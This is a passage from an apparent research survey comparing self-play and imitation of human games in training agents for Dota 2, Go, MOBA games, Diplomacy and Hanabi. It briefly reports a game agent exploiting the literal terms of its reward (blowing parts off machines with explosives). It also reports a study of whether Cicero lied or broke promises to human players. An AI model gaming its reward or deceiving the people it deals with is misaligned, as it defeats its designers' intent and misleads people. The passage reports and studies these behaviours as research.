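Over four days in April, OpenAI let the public play against the agent, which won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so some beat it more than once. The agent's wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. Without those games, it still won 99.0 per cent. All the games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once.

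The designers then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random parameters on the final version of the software. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original's computation, and won over 98 per cent of games against the final OpenAI Five. The original, which had gone through more than twenty changes to its network and to the game, levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun. An agent's early training can therefore hold it back later, even without human games. Both agents had the same reward and scripts, so comparing them doesn't show how much the designers' knowledge contributed.

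### How closely it played like people

OpenAI reported in 2018 that OpenAI Five had learned recognisable strategies without human data. Brooke Chan, one of its developers, told The Register that June that the agent had learned through self-play to give up vulnerable territory in exchange for some of its opponent's (*What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018). It had also discovered creep blocking, which means standing in front of one's own soldiers to slow their advance. Researchers had needed to teach that trick to the 2017 version, which played one against one.

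Berner and colleagues use human players' comments to describe later changes in the agent's style. Early in training, the agent preferred large fights to gathering resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but it could not recover from falling behind. As it improved, it played more like people. It gave more of the team's gold to its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and when it was behind it avoided fights and gathered resources.

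The final agent still differed from human players in three ways. It moved heroes between areas of the map far more often than human teams, which mostly keep to their assignments. It attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, whereas people tend to retreat. It also readily used up items and slow-recharging abilities, which people save for a better opportunity.

This evidence is informal, since nobody measured how often the agent's choices matched those of human players. The designers also point out that the reward probably influenced its style. Rewarding gold and tower kills directly encourages some human habits, so the agent did not rediscover them entirely by itself.

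### The missing comparison

OpenAI's team never trained a version of OpenAI Five with human games, so their results don't show whether human games would have made the agent stronger or quicker to train. A comparison with AlphaStar suggests that OpenAI Five might have needed less play with them. Each AlphaStar agent started as a network trained to imitate human players and had about 200 years of play, while OpenAI Five had 45,000. But the games, networks and rewards all differ, and OpenAI's team was not trying to use as few games as possible.

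AlphaStar's test without human data ended below the weakest built-in opponent, but it differed too much from OpenAI Five's training to show that StarCraft II requires human games and Dota 2 does not. The AlphaStar version trained for about two days, without the intermediate rewards and scripted purchases that OpenAI Five had. StarCraft II may also be harder to start learning by trial and error, because a player must build an economy before having an army. A Dota 2 player controls one hero from the start, and the team's soldiers march without orders.

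Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, given hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations. The convergence guarantee for zero-sum games lends this some support. Five copies of one policy controlled each team, so the agent did not need to learn anyone else's conventions. The self-play Diplomacy agent DORA shows how much can change when the other players are people with their own conventions.

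### Go with and without human games

Go offers a better comparison because DeepMind built strong programs both with and without human games. AlphaGo learned from expert games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters and the rules of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training as a cycle in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

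1. The program plays against itself and uses tree search to choose each move.
2. A neural network trains to predict the moves that the search chose and who won each game.
3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which choose better moves for the network to learn from.

The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates the program's own search instead of human players. A prior cloned from human play pulls the program towards what people usually do, whereas this prior improves each time the search does. *AlphaStar Unplugged* found that a similar cycle failed after one step when the agent had only recorded games to learn from, but AlphaGo Zero could correct its mistakes by playing new games.

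Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the published version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. The two programs differed in design as well as in data, so the score does not isolate the effect of human games.

To test that effect more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating the second network within a day of starting to learn. Jacob and colleagues later saw the same separation between strength and human-likeness in KataGo.

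That comparison is between self-play and imitation alone. AlphaGo Master is a more relevant opponent because it had nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and then trained by self-play. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. Master also used inputs designed by Go experts, so the human games may not be why it was weaker, but there is no sign that they gave it a lasting advantage.

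DeepMind then extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes from these results that reward and search are enough to discover superhuman strategies in the three games. All three have two players, no hidden information and exact rules that a computer can simulate quickly. Search can therefore look ahead reliably, which is much harder in Dota 2 or StarCraft II, where each side sees only part of the map.

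### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings, a mobile game made by the Chinese company Tencent, resembles Dota 2. Tencent's researchers built agents for it both by imitation and by self-play.

*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that people use the one-against-one mode mainly to practise with a hero and play their formal matches in teams of five. Good recordings of the mode were therefore too scarce for imitation, and the agent had to learn from reward. The game has about 10⁶⁰⁰ possible states, compared with 10¹⁷⁰ in Go.

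Recordings of human games in the five-against-five version are plentiful. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020) describes an agent that learned this version by imitation alone and competed with players near the top of the game's ranking. It came much closer to strong human play than AlphaStar's agents trained only by imitation did in StarCraft II.

The self-play agent in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) can play 40 heroes, more than twice as many as OpenAI Five, and beats top human players by a statistically significant margin. Several teacher agents first learned by self-play with limited sets of heroes, and a single network then learned to imitate all of them before training further. This is the same kind of imitation used to copy human players, except that the network learns from trained agents.

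The two team agents fit the common pattern in which imitation reaches good human play and reward training goes beyond it. Comparing them doesn't show whether the self-play agent would have benefited from starting as the clone, because their training methods differ in much more than the use of human games.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a general reason to expect this pattern. It argued that a system trained on a fixed set of examples can be only as good as those examples, while the games available in self-play improve with the agent. The claim about fixed examples is too strong, since clones of weak players can beat the people they copied. The improving supply of games is the main attraction of self-play, provided that the agent keeps finding better strategies instead of cycling through the same ones.

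### Playing style specified through reward

Self-play that rewards only winning tends to produce a single style of play. Game developers often want several, for instance to test a new level with both cautious and aggressive players. They can copy those styles from recorded games or write a reward for each one. The three systems described next learned without recorded human play.

Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, describe a style by six numbers between 0 and 1, including how much of the map a player visits, how close they stay to their teammate, and what share of their points comes from killing opponents. At the start of each training game, every agent receives a random target b*. Its current style b starts at zero, and at each step it earns

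r = c · ( ‖b_before − b*‖ − ‖b_after − b*‖ ) / ‖b*‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance and c is 10. Over a whole game, the steps add up to c · (1 − ‖b_final − b*‖ / ‖b*‖), so an agent that hits its target exactly earns 10. For a simplified style with two numbers, a target of (0.6, 0.8) and a final result of (0.6, 0.5) would earn 7.

The target serves much the same purpose as AlphaStar's strategy statistic z, but it is drawn from a uniform distribution instead of a human game. The designers supplied some knowledge of the game by excluding impossible targets, such as never moving. In their small two-against-two game, the agent covered a wide range of styles and matched score-related targets well. It moved around more than its targets specified, and it had trouble keeping the right distance from a teammate that was pursuing its own target. An agent trained only to maximise its score settled on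 one style, close to what the researchers call a collector.

Cilan and Özgövde note that a developer could calculate the six numbers from a real person's games and set them as the target without further training. Human records would then be used after training, as a short description of one player. But an agent can match all six averages and still make decisions no person would make, and their tests compare the agent with its targets, not with people.

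Sony's researchers keep the task reward and add adjustable style rewards to it. The reward used by Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, is

r = r_task + Σ θᵢ · rᵢ,

where rᵢ rewards style i and θᵢ is its weight. The agent sees the weights as part of its input and trains on its own games with many different settings, so a user can change them after training. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the agent could go up to 60 per cent further before a pit stop by saving fuel or tyres, at a cost of two to three seconds per lap.

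In the action game Horizon Forbidden West, the agent learned 18 styles for fighting 19 kinds of machine. Stronger style weights could lower its win rate, which fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 40 when the researchers turned up the preference for close combat. A penalty for departing from human play involves the same trade-off, but here the user can choose the balance after training. The agent also followed the literal terms of a reward more than its purpose. When rewarded for removing parts from the machines, it learned to blow them off with explosives, which the researchers call a crude strategy. An agent trained to imitate players who carefully shoot off one part at a time would probably not have learned this.

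A person's style also changes during a game. Mohammed Shifan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *RIDGE*, give the example of a hungry player who stops exploring and looks for food. They wrote separate rewards for an Explorer, a Survivor, a Craftsman and a Warrior and weighted them according to the state of the game, such as by raising the Survivor's weight when health or food runs low. Each reward has its own value function, as in AlphaStar, so changing the weights does not disturb the value predictions.

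They tested the method in Crafter, a simplified survival game similar to Minecraft.

| Agent | Makes a wooden pickaxe | Makes a wooden sword |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Craftsman reward | 70% | 16% |
| Trained on the Warrior reward | 12% | 79% |
| Trained on the changing mixture | 32% | 26% |

The mixed agent was the only one with substantial success at both swords and pickaxes. Its sword rate is 10 points higher than the Craftsman's, but its pickaxe rate is 38 points lower. Each figure averages only three training runs. Giving the same four rewards fixed, equal weights led to an overall score 30 to 50 per cent lower than the changing mixture, so adapting to the situation helped. The agent was not compared with human players, so it is unclear whether it switches goals when a person would.

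*Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) goes further by making the preference for winning adjustable, along with the spacing between players and the type of shot.

Reward works best for styles that a designer can name and measure. Cilan and Özgövde describe an earlier system, CARI, in which the user sets reward weights, and point out that nobody can infer a particular person's weights from how they play. CARI's designers later built a version that uses human data as a reference to keep its styles consistent with real players' styles. Recorded games also contain habits that no designer has thought to describe, such as the finesse in Hanabi, and designers can't write rewards for those.

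## Diplomacy and other games played with people

Self-play can be enough in a two-player zero-sum game, partly because every equilibrium of such a game has the same value. In seven-player Diplomacy and in Hanabi, an agent also has to play an equilibrium that its human partners use.

### Equally good conventions

In Diplomacy, two units of equal strength block each other, so taking a defended province usually requires a second unit to support the attack. That unit can belong to another player, but the support order has to match the attack exactly. For example, if France and Germany each have one unit that can reach a province defended by an enemy, they usually have to agree on which unit will attack and which will support it.

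| | Germany supports France | Germany attacks |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | the enemy loses the province | the attack fails |
| France supports Germany | the attack fails | the enemy loses the province |

Both successful arrangements are equilibria, because neither player gains by changing its order alone. Copies of one agent will settle on one of them during self-play, and they get the same reward either way. If people choose the first arrangement nine times in ten, an agent that has learned the second will take the province with them only one time in ten.

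A game contains many choices like this. If there are ten, each with two equally good answers, two separately trained agents would agree on all ten about one time in a thousand. In no-press Diplomacy, people signal their choices through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance. An agent has to understand those signals and send ones that people understand.

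### Self-play after imitation

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate players in more than 150,000 recorded games. They then trained it further by self-play, with one policy controlling all seven players. The reward averaged two parts: a point gained or lost with each supply centre during the game, and 34 points at the end, which went to the winner or were shared in a draw. They did not penalise the policy for departing from the original imitation-trained network.

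The measure of cooperation was how often a player's support orders went to another player's unit. Such a support counted as effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

| Games | Supports given to another player | Effective share of those | Effective supports for others, as a share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
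| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Clone | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Clone after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

After self-play, the agent supported other players more often, but its effective support fell by more than a third. Paquette and colleagues point out that simple reward training also fails to produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains in the short run by betraying the other.

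A test of strength alone would not have shown the change. The clone scored 28.1 and the self-play agent 27.4 on TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo that also handles games with many players, and the difference was not significant. Results also depended on the other players. One self-play agent among six clones finished first in 17.5 per cent of games, a little above the 14.3 per cent expected if all seven players were equally strong, while one clone among six self-play agents finished first in only 6.5 per cent.

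### DORA, trained without human games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent, DORA, without human games. DORA starts from random parameters and learns through self-play. On each turn, one network proposes likely orders for every player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. The program computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders and trains both networks on the result.

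Without human examples, the first network may never propose a strong order. In one game against a person, an early version played France and treated its advanced army as safe. Austria had more than four million possible sets of orders, only two of which would dislodge the army, and the person quickly found one. To find such orders, DORA starts with a set that already looks good, picks a spot on the map, and randomly changes the orders of the units around it. It tests about 1,000 variations and adds the best one to its candidates if it is clearly an improvement. In the two-player version of the game, this raised the agent's final rating from 927 to 1,023 Elo, while testing completely random orders raised it only to 956.

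The two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, keeps the huge number of possible orders but has no alliances. DORA played 26 games against five leading players, who could all practise against it beforehand. One of them was ranked first on the main website for the variant. DORA's average score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for lucky choices. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. DORA was superhuman in this version but exploitable, as an agent trained solely to beat it won about 90 per cent of their games.

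Bakhtin and colleagues had no human opponents in the seven-player game, so they used SearchBot, an earlier agent that adds one-step search to a clone, as a human-like opponent. They also trained a variant of DORA that started from a clone. The table gives one agent's average score against six copies of another. If the two were equally strong, that score would be 14.3 per cent.

| One agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-initialised agents |
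|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below an equal share among the SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Two DORAs that differed only in the random numbers used during training each scored only 3 to 8 per cent against six copies of the other. This is strong evidence that self-play settles on conventions that outsiders can't join, even outsiders trained in the same way.

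The human-initialised agent was much better suited to human-like opponents, but only because its designers took its candidate orders from a frozen clone throughout self-play and ended training early. With the frozen clone, its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3 per cent after 50,000 updates to 28.4 per cent after 300,000. When the candidates came from the changing network instead, it scored 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 per cent after 300,000. The benefit of the human start therefore shrank as self-play continued, and freezing the candidates slowed the decline without stopping it.

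Neither agent closely resembled human players. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted 29.1 per cent of the orders in human games and the human-initialised agent predicted 37.8 per cent, and they describe both as poor.

### Training with a range of human-like players

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues kept DORA's training cycle but changed how it computes the equilibrium. They started from piKL-hedge, which gives each player one fixed penalty weight λ. In their new method, distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), each player draws a λ at random in every round. A high λ represents a player who plays much like the clone, and a low λ one who finds stronger orders even if they are unusual.

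The mixture produces a more realistic pattern of mistakes than a single λ. Suppose a player chooses between two orders that people find equally natural, and the worse one gives 0.05 less reward. A player with λ = 0.01 chooses the worse order 0.7 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 0.1 chooses it 38 per cent of the time, so an even mixture chooses it 19 per cent of the time. A single λ of 0.035 gives the same 19 per cent. But if the worse order is a serious blunder that gives 0.5 less reward, a player with the single λ would choose it about once in 1.7 million turns, and the mixture would choose it about once in 300.

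The training method, called RL-DiL-piKL, works as follows.

1. A clone learns from about 46,000 online games, training only on the orders of players in the top half of the ratings. A frozen copy becomes the anchor policy, and self-play starts from the clone's policy and value networks.
2. On each turn of a self-play game, the policy network proposes up to 50 candidate sets of orders for each player.
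3. For 256 rounds, every player draws a new λ and uses it to play a round of piKL-hedge.
4. The value network trains towards the average value of the positions that this equilibrium leads to.
5. The policy network trains to predict the equilibrium policy for a randomly drawn λ, so it learns to propose both typical human orders and stronger ones.
6. The players submit orders using a randomly drawn λ, and the game moves to the next turn.

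Step 4 uses the same update as DORA,

V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · ( r + γ · Σ σ(a) · V(s′) ).

Here V(s) is the value of position s, r is the reward, σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of the players' combined orders a, and s′ is the position those orders produce. The learning rate α controls how much each update changes the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. A position therefore has a high value only if the player would do well from it against a mixture of ordinary and strong human-like players. In DORA's training, the same formula gives the position's value against other DORA agents.

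The anchor and the range of λ stay the same throughout training. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of the agent. Diplodocus-Low drew λ from between 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High drew it from between 0.01 and 0.1. Neither needed DORA's method for finding new orders, because the human anchor supplied enough variety.

During a match, the agent runs the search again, assuming that each player, including itself, has a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 with equal probability. It then submits orders from its policy for λ = 0.0001. Because the other players don't know the agent's λ, the search has them respond to its average policy across the four values, while the agent plays close to its strongest. On the first turn, it uses higher values and submits orders at λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and human-like.

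Bakhtin and colleagues also prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, the policies converge to the single equilibrium of the penalised game. This result applies to the policies of the final rounds, whereas the earlier theorem for piKL-hedge applied only to the average policy across rounds. Neither theorem covers seven-player games.

### Responding to a clone

A simpler way to prepare an agent to play with people is to train it to maximize its score against clones. Bakhtin and colleagues used the same training system to build such an agent, BRBot. One player in each game used λ = 0, and the others used a λ so large that they copied the clone.

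BRBot learns to exploit the clone's mistakes, which people make less often. Suppose a clone holding a defensive line leaves a gap on 5 per cent of turns. Over ten turns, an attacker has a 40 per cent chance of seeing a gap, so BRBot would learn to keep attacking. Against a person who never leaves the gap, the attack wastes units. In Diplodocus's training, the other players also try to win, so they mostly avoid serious blunders.

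Both agents played in a pool of other programs, along with DORA and its relatives.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| Human-initialised DORA, candidates from a frozen clone | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| Human-initialised DORA, candidates from the changing network | 15% |
| DORA | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so Diplodocus's lead is not due to chance. However, the test suited Diplodocus because five of the eight agents in the pool also used DiL-piKL search and therefore resembled the players it had trained to expect.

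### The tournament

The best test was a tournament of 200 no-press games involving 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which. Bakhtin and colleagues paid the people by the hour instead of by result, to reduce the temptation to collude. Players had five minutes per turn, and games ended at random from the game year 1909 onwards, so nobody could plan around a known last turn.

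Four agents played 50 games each. The table shows the agents and some of the people, with their Elo ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
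| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |
| 43 | Human | −187 | 1% ± 1% | 7 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The Elo ratings also account for the strength of each player's opponents and for the country they played, since France has a better starting position than England, for example. Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages than at least one of the agents, but one averaged 35 per cent over only two games and the other scored 29 per cent in a single game.

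Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. They conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is much more reliable, at 14 points with a standard error of 5, and is the clearest evidence from matches with people that self-play from scratch is a poor way to train an agent for Diplomacy.

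The contractor running the tournament mistakenly ended about the first 80 games earlier than the rules allowed. All the agents had trained on the intended rules, and the mistake may have affected some of them more than others.

### Expert judgements

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three experts to review the tournament games. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one for each country, without knowing which agent had played them.

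| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human-like | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred ally | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts preferred a Diplodocus agent on every question, but they disagreed sharply about the two versions. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while Expert 2 called it very weak. Expert 1 also judged Diplodocus-High the most human-like agent but the least appealing to work with, because it seemed to give cooperation little priority. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

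The experts also described how the other agents failed to cooperate. DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and did not account for people taking revenge. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly expected Russia not to attack. BRBot offered support to almost everyone, sometimes helping other players towards its own supply centres. Expert 1 pointed out that signalling friendship to every player at once conveys nothing.

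### Accuracy and score during training

As reward training continued, Bakhtin and colleagues tracked each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, an agent that adds search to a clone, and its prediction accuracy on about 630 human games that the clone had not trained on. DORA and the human-initialised agent without frozen candidates drifted away from human play and did much worse on both measures. Diplodocus-High's score rose considerably while its accuracy stayed high.

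The accuracy figure is for the policy network, which trains partly to predict the choices of players with λ = 0.1 and so stays fairly close to human play. In a match, the agent uses search and submits orders at λ = 0.0001, so its orders probably match people's somewhat less often than the figure implies.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the new search alone. Adding DiL-piKL at play time to networks trained only on human games barely improved on search without a penalty, but it helped a great deal when the networks had also been trained with it. This is probably because a value network trained only on human games estimates how ordinary players would do from a position, and those estimates are inaccurate for an agent that plays better than they do.

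### Cicero

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages, so an agent needs human data for its language as well as its strategy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, an agent built at Meta with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. Cicero infers what the other players believe and intend from their conversations, plans its orders using search and reinforcement learning, and writes messages to further the plan. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which describes a way of testing any language model at the game, notes that Cicero required extensive training on human data.

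Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. These results do not separate the effect of its messages from that of its orders.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of Cicero's messages from that of its moves. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven sides but only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent Cicero's normal messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained 0.2 more supply centres than random ones, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

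This suggests that Cicero's strategy matters more than its messages, but the test may understate the value of talking to people. Seven copies of one agent have the same habits, so they have little to negotiate. A person doesn't know those habits, so without a message they might not give the matching support order, and the attack could fail.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each, who knew they were playing against a program, and Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. It would win 20 or more by luck only about one time in 100, so it was probably stronger than the people, though less dominant than its win rate suggests. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same country. The gap was largest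 for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

To study honesty, they asked people to label each message they sent or received as true or a lie. They also trained a program to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the orders that followed.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
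| Messages containing a promise that the sender then broke | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Suggested moves that the recipient adopted after planning something else | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it broke about half as many promises as they did. The broken-promise figures are rough because they come from a program that missed about three in ten broken promises, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real. The program also counted unannounced changes of plan as broken promises, and it couldn't detect broken alliances or misleading hints. The results therefore show that Cicero usually made the moves it had promised, but not that it was honest.

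The human players were less honest with Cicero than with each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5 per cent), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. This matters for any agent that learns from human games, because people may treat a player they know is a program differently from the human players in those games.

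Cicero also became easier to recognise as a game went on. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how well people identified it with the F-score, which combines the share of programs they found with the share of their accusations that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, where 1 is perfect. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player as people did, and its messages were more about immediate moves than about building an alliance. Imitating human messages made its English fluent, but people still found it less persuasive than human players.

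*Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests, based on this analysis, that specialised training in communication may matter less than researchers had thought. Some newer agents start from a general-purpose language model, which has already learned English and some strategy from ordinary text. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, fine-tunes one for the no-press game and tests it against Cicero.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

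Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use clones as partners instead. Fukushima and Puphal trace the practice to Carroll and colleagues (2019), who trained agents to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a cramped kitchen. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained with a clone of human players as their partner. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a clone they did much worse than the agents trained with one. In games with real people, the agents trained with a clone again did better, but by a smaller margin.

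Others have tried to prepare agents for human partners without any human data. Their methods discourage conventions that a stranger could not guess.

- Other-Play changes the labels between partners during training, for example by shuffling the card colours in Hanabi. An agent can't then learn that "blue" means "play your leftmost card", because the partner may see a different colour.
- Off-belief learning trains a first agent to read hints only literally. A second agent learns to interpret the first one's play, a third learns from the second, and so on, so that conventions develop in a predictable order.
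- Fictitious co-play, by Strouse and colleagues (2021), trains an agent with many self-play partners, including early and unskilled versions of each, so it meets a range of habits and abilities. In Overcooked, it scored higher with people than agents trained by ordinary self-play or with a clone, and people preferred it as a partner.

Strouse and colleagues' result is the best evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without imitating them, but Overcooked has few conventions, and an agent can often adapt by watching where its partner goes. Bakhtin and colleagues note that these methods have succeeded in simplified settings but have not been shown to compete with people in large cooperative games.

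Hanabi depends much more on conventions. Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play it with an agent trained by Other-Play and with a program that followed hand-written rules. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally disliked the learned one. Score alone therefore doesn't fully measure how well an agent works with people.

The conventions that agents develop without human data also differ from people's. Fukushima and Puphal measured how much plays rely on shared conventions, both for people and for five levels of off-belief agents. This convention gap was 1.6 percentage points for the first level, 21.7 for the fifth and 26.2 for people. For the conventions that both groups use, people were about as close to the second level as to the fifth. The largest difference was in the finesse, a hint about one card that prompts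 the partner to play another.

| Plays following a colour hint about a different card | Fifth-level agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all plays | 0.28% | 2.64% |
| Convention gap (percentage points) | 13.7 | 61.3 |

The fifth-level agents average 24.16 points when they play with copies of themselves, compared with 18.52 in the games between people, so they lose little by not using this convention with each other. If they played with a person who expected them to understand the convention, they would probably miss the hint.

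Clones are an imperfect substitute for human partners when testing whether an agent can play well with people. AH2AC2, a Hanabi benchmark published in 2025, evaluates agents with partners cloned from human games. If those clones have lost rare human conventions, as happened with Fukushima and Puphal's clone, the benchmark can't test whether an agent understands those conventions.

Hu and colleagues, whose Hanabi model with an adjustable pull towards human play was described earlier, tested their full method with people in 2022. Like the designers of Diplodocus, they used search to build a model of players at several skill levels, trained an agent to respond to it while staying close to human play, and added regularised search during the game. With a varied group of people it had not played with before, the agent scored higher than expert human partners did. Experts who played repeatedly with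 both this agent and a plain best response to a clone also did better with this agent. The Diplomacy tournament was too small to settle that comparison.
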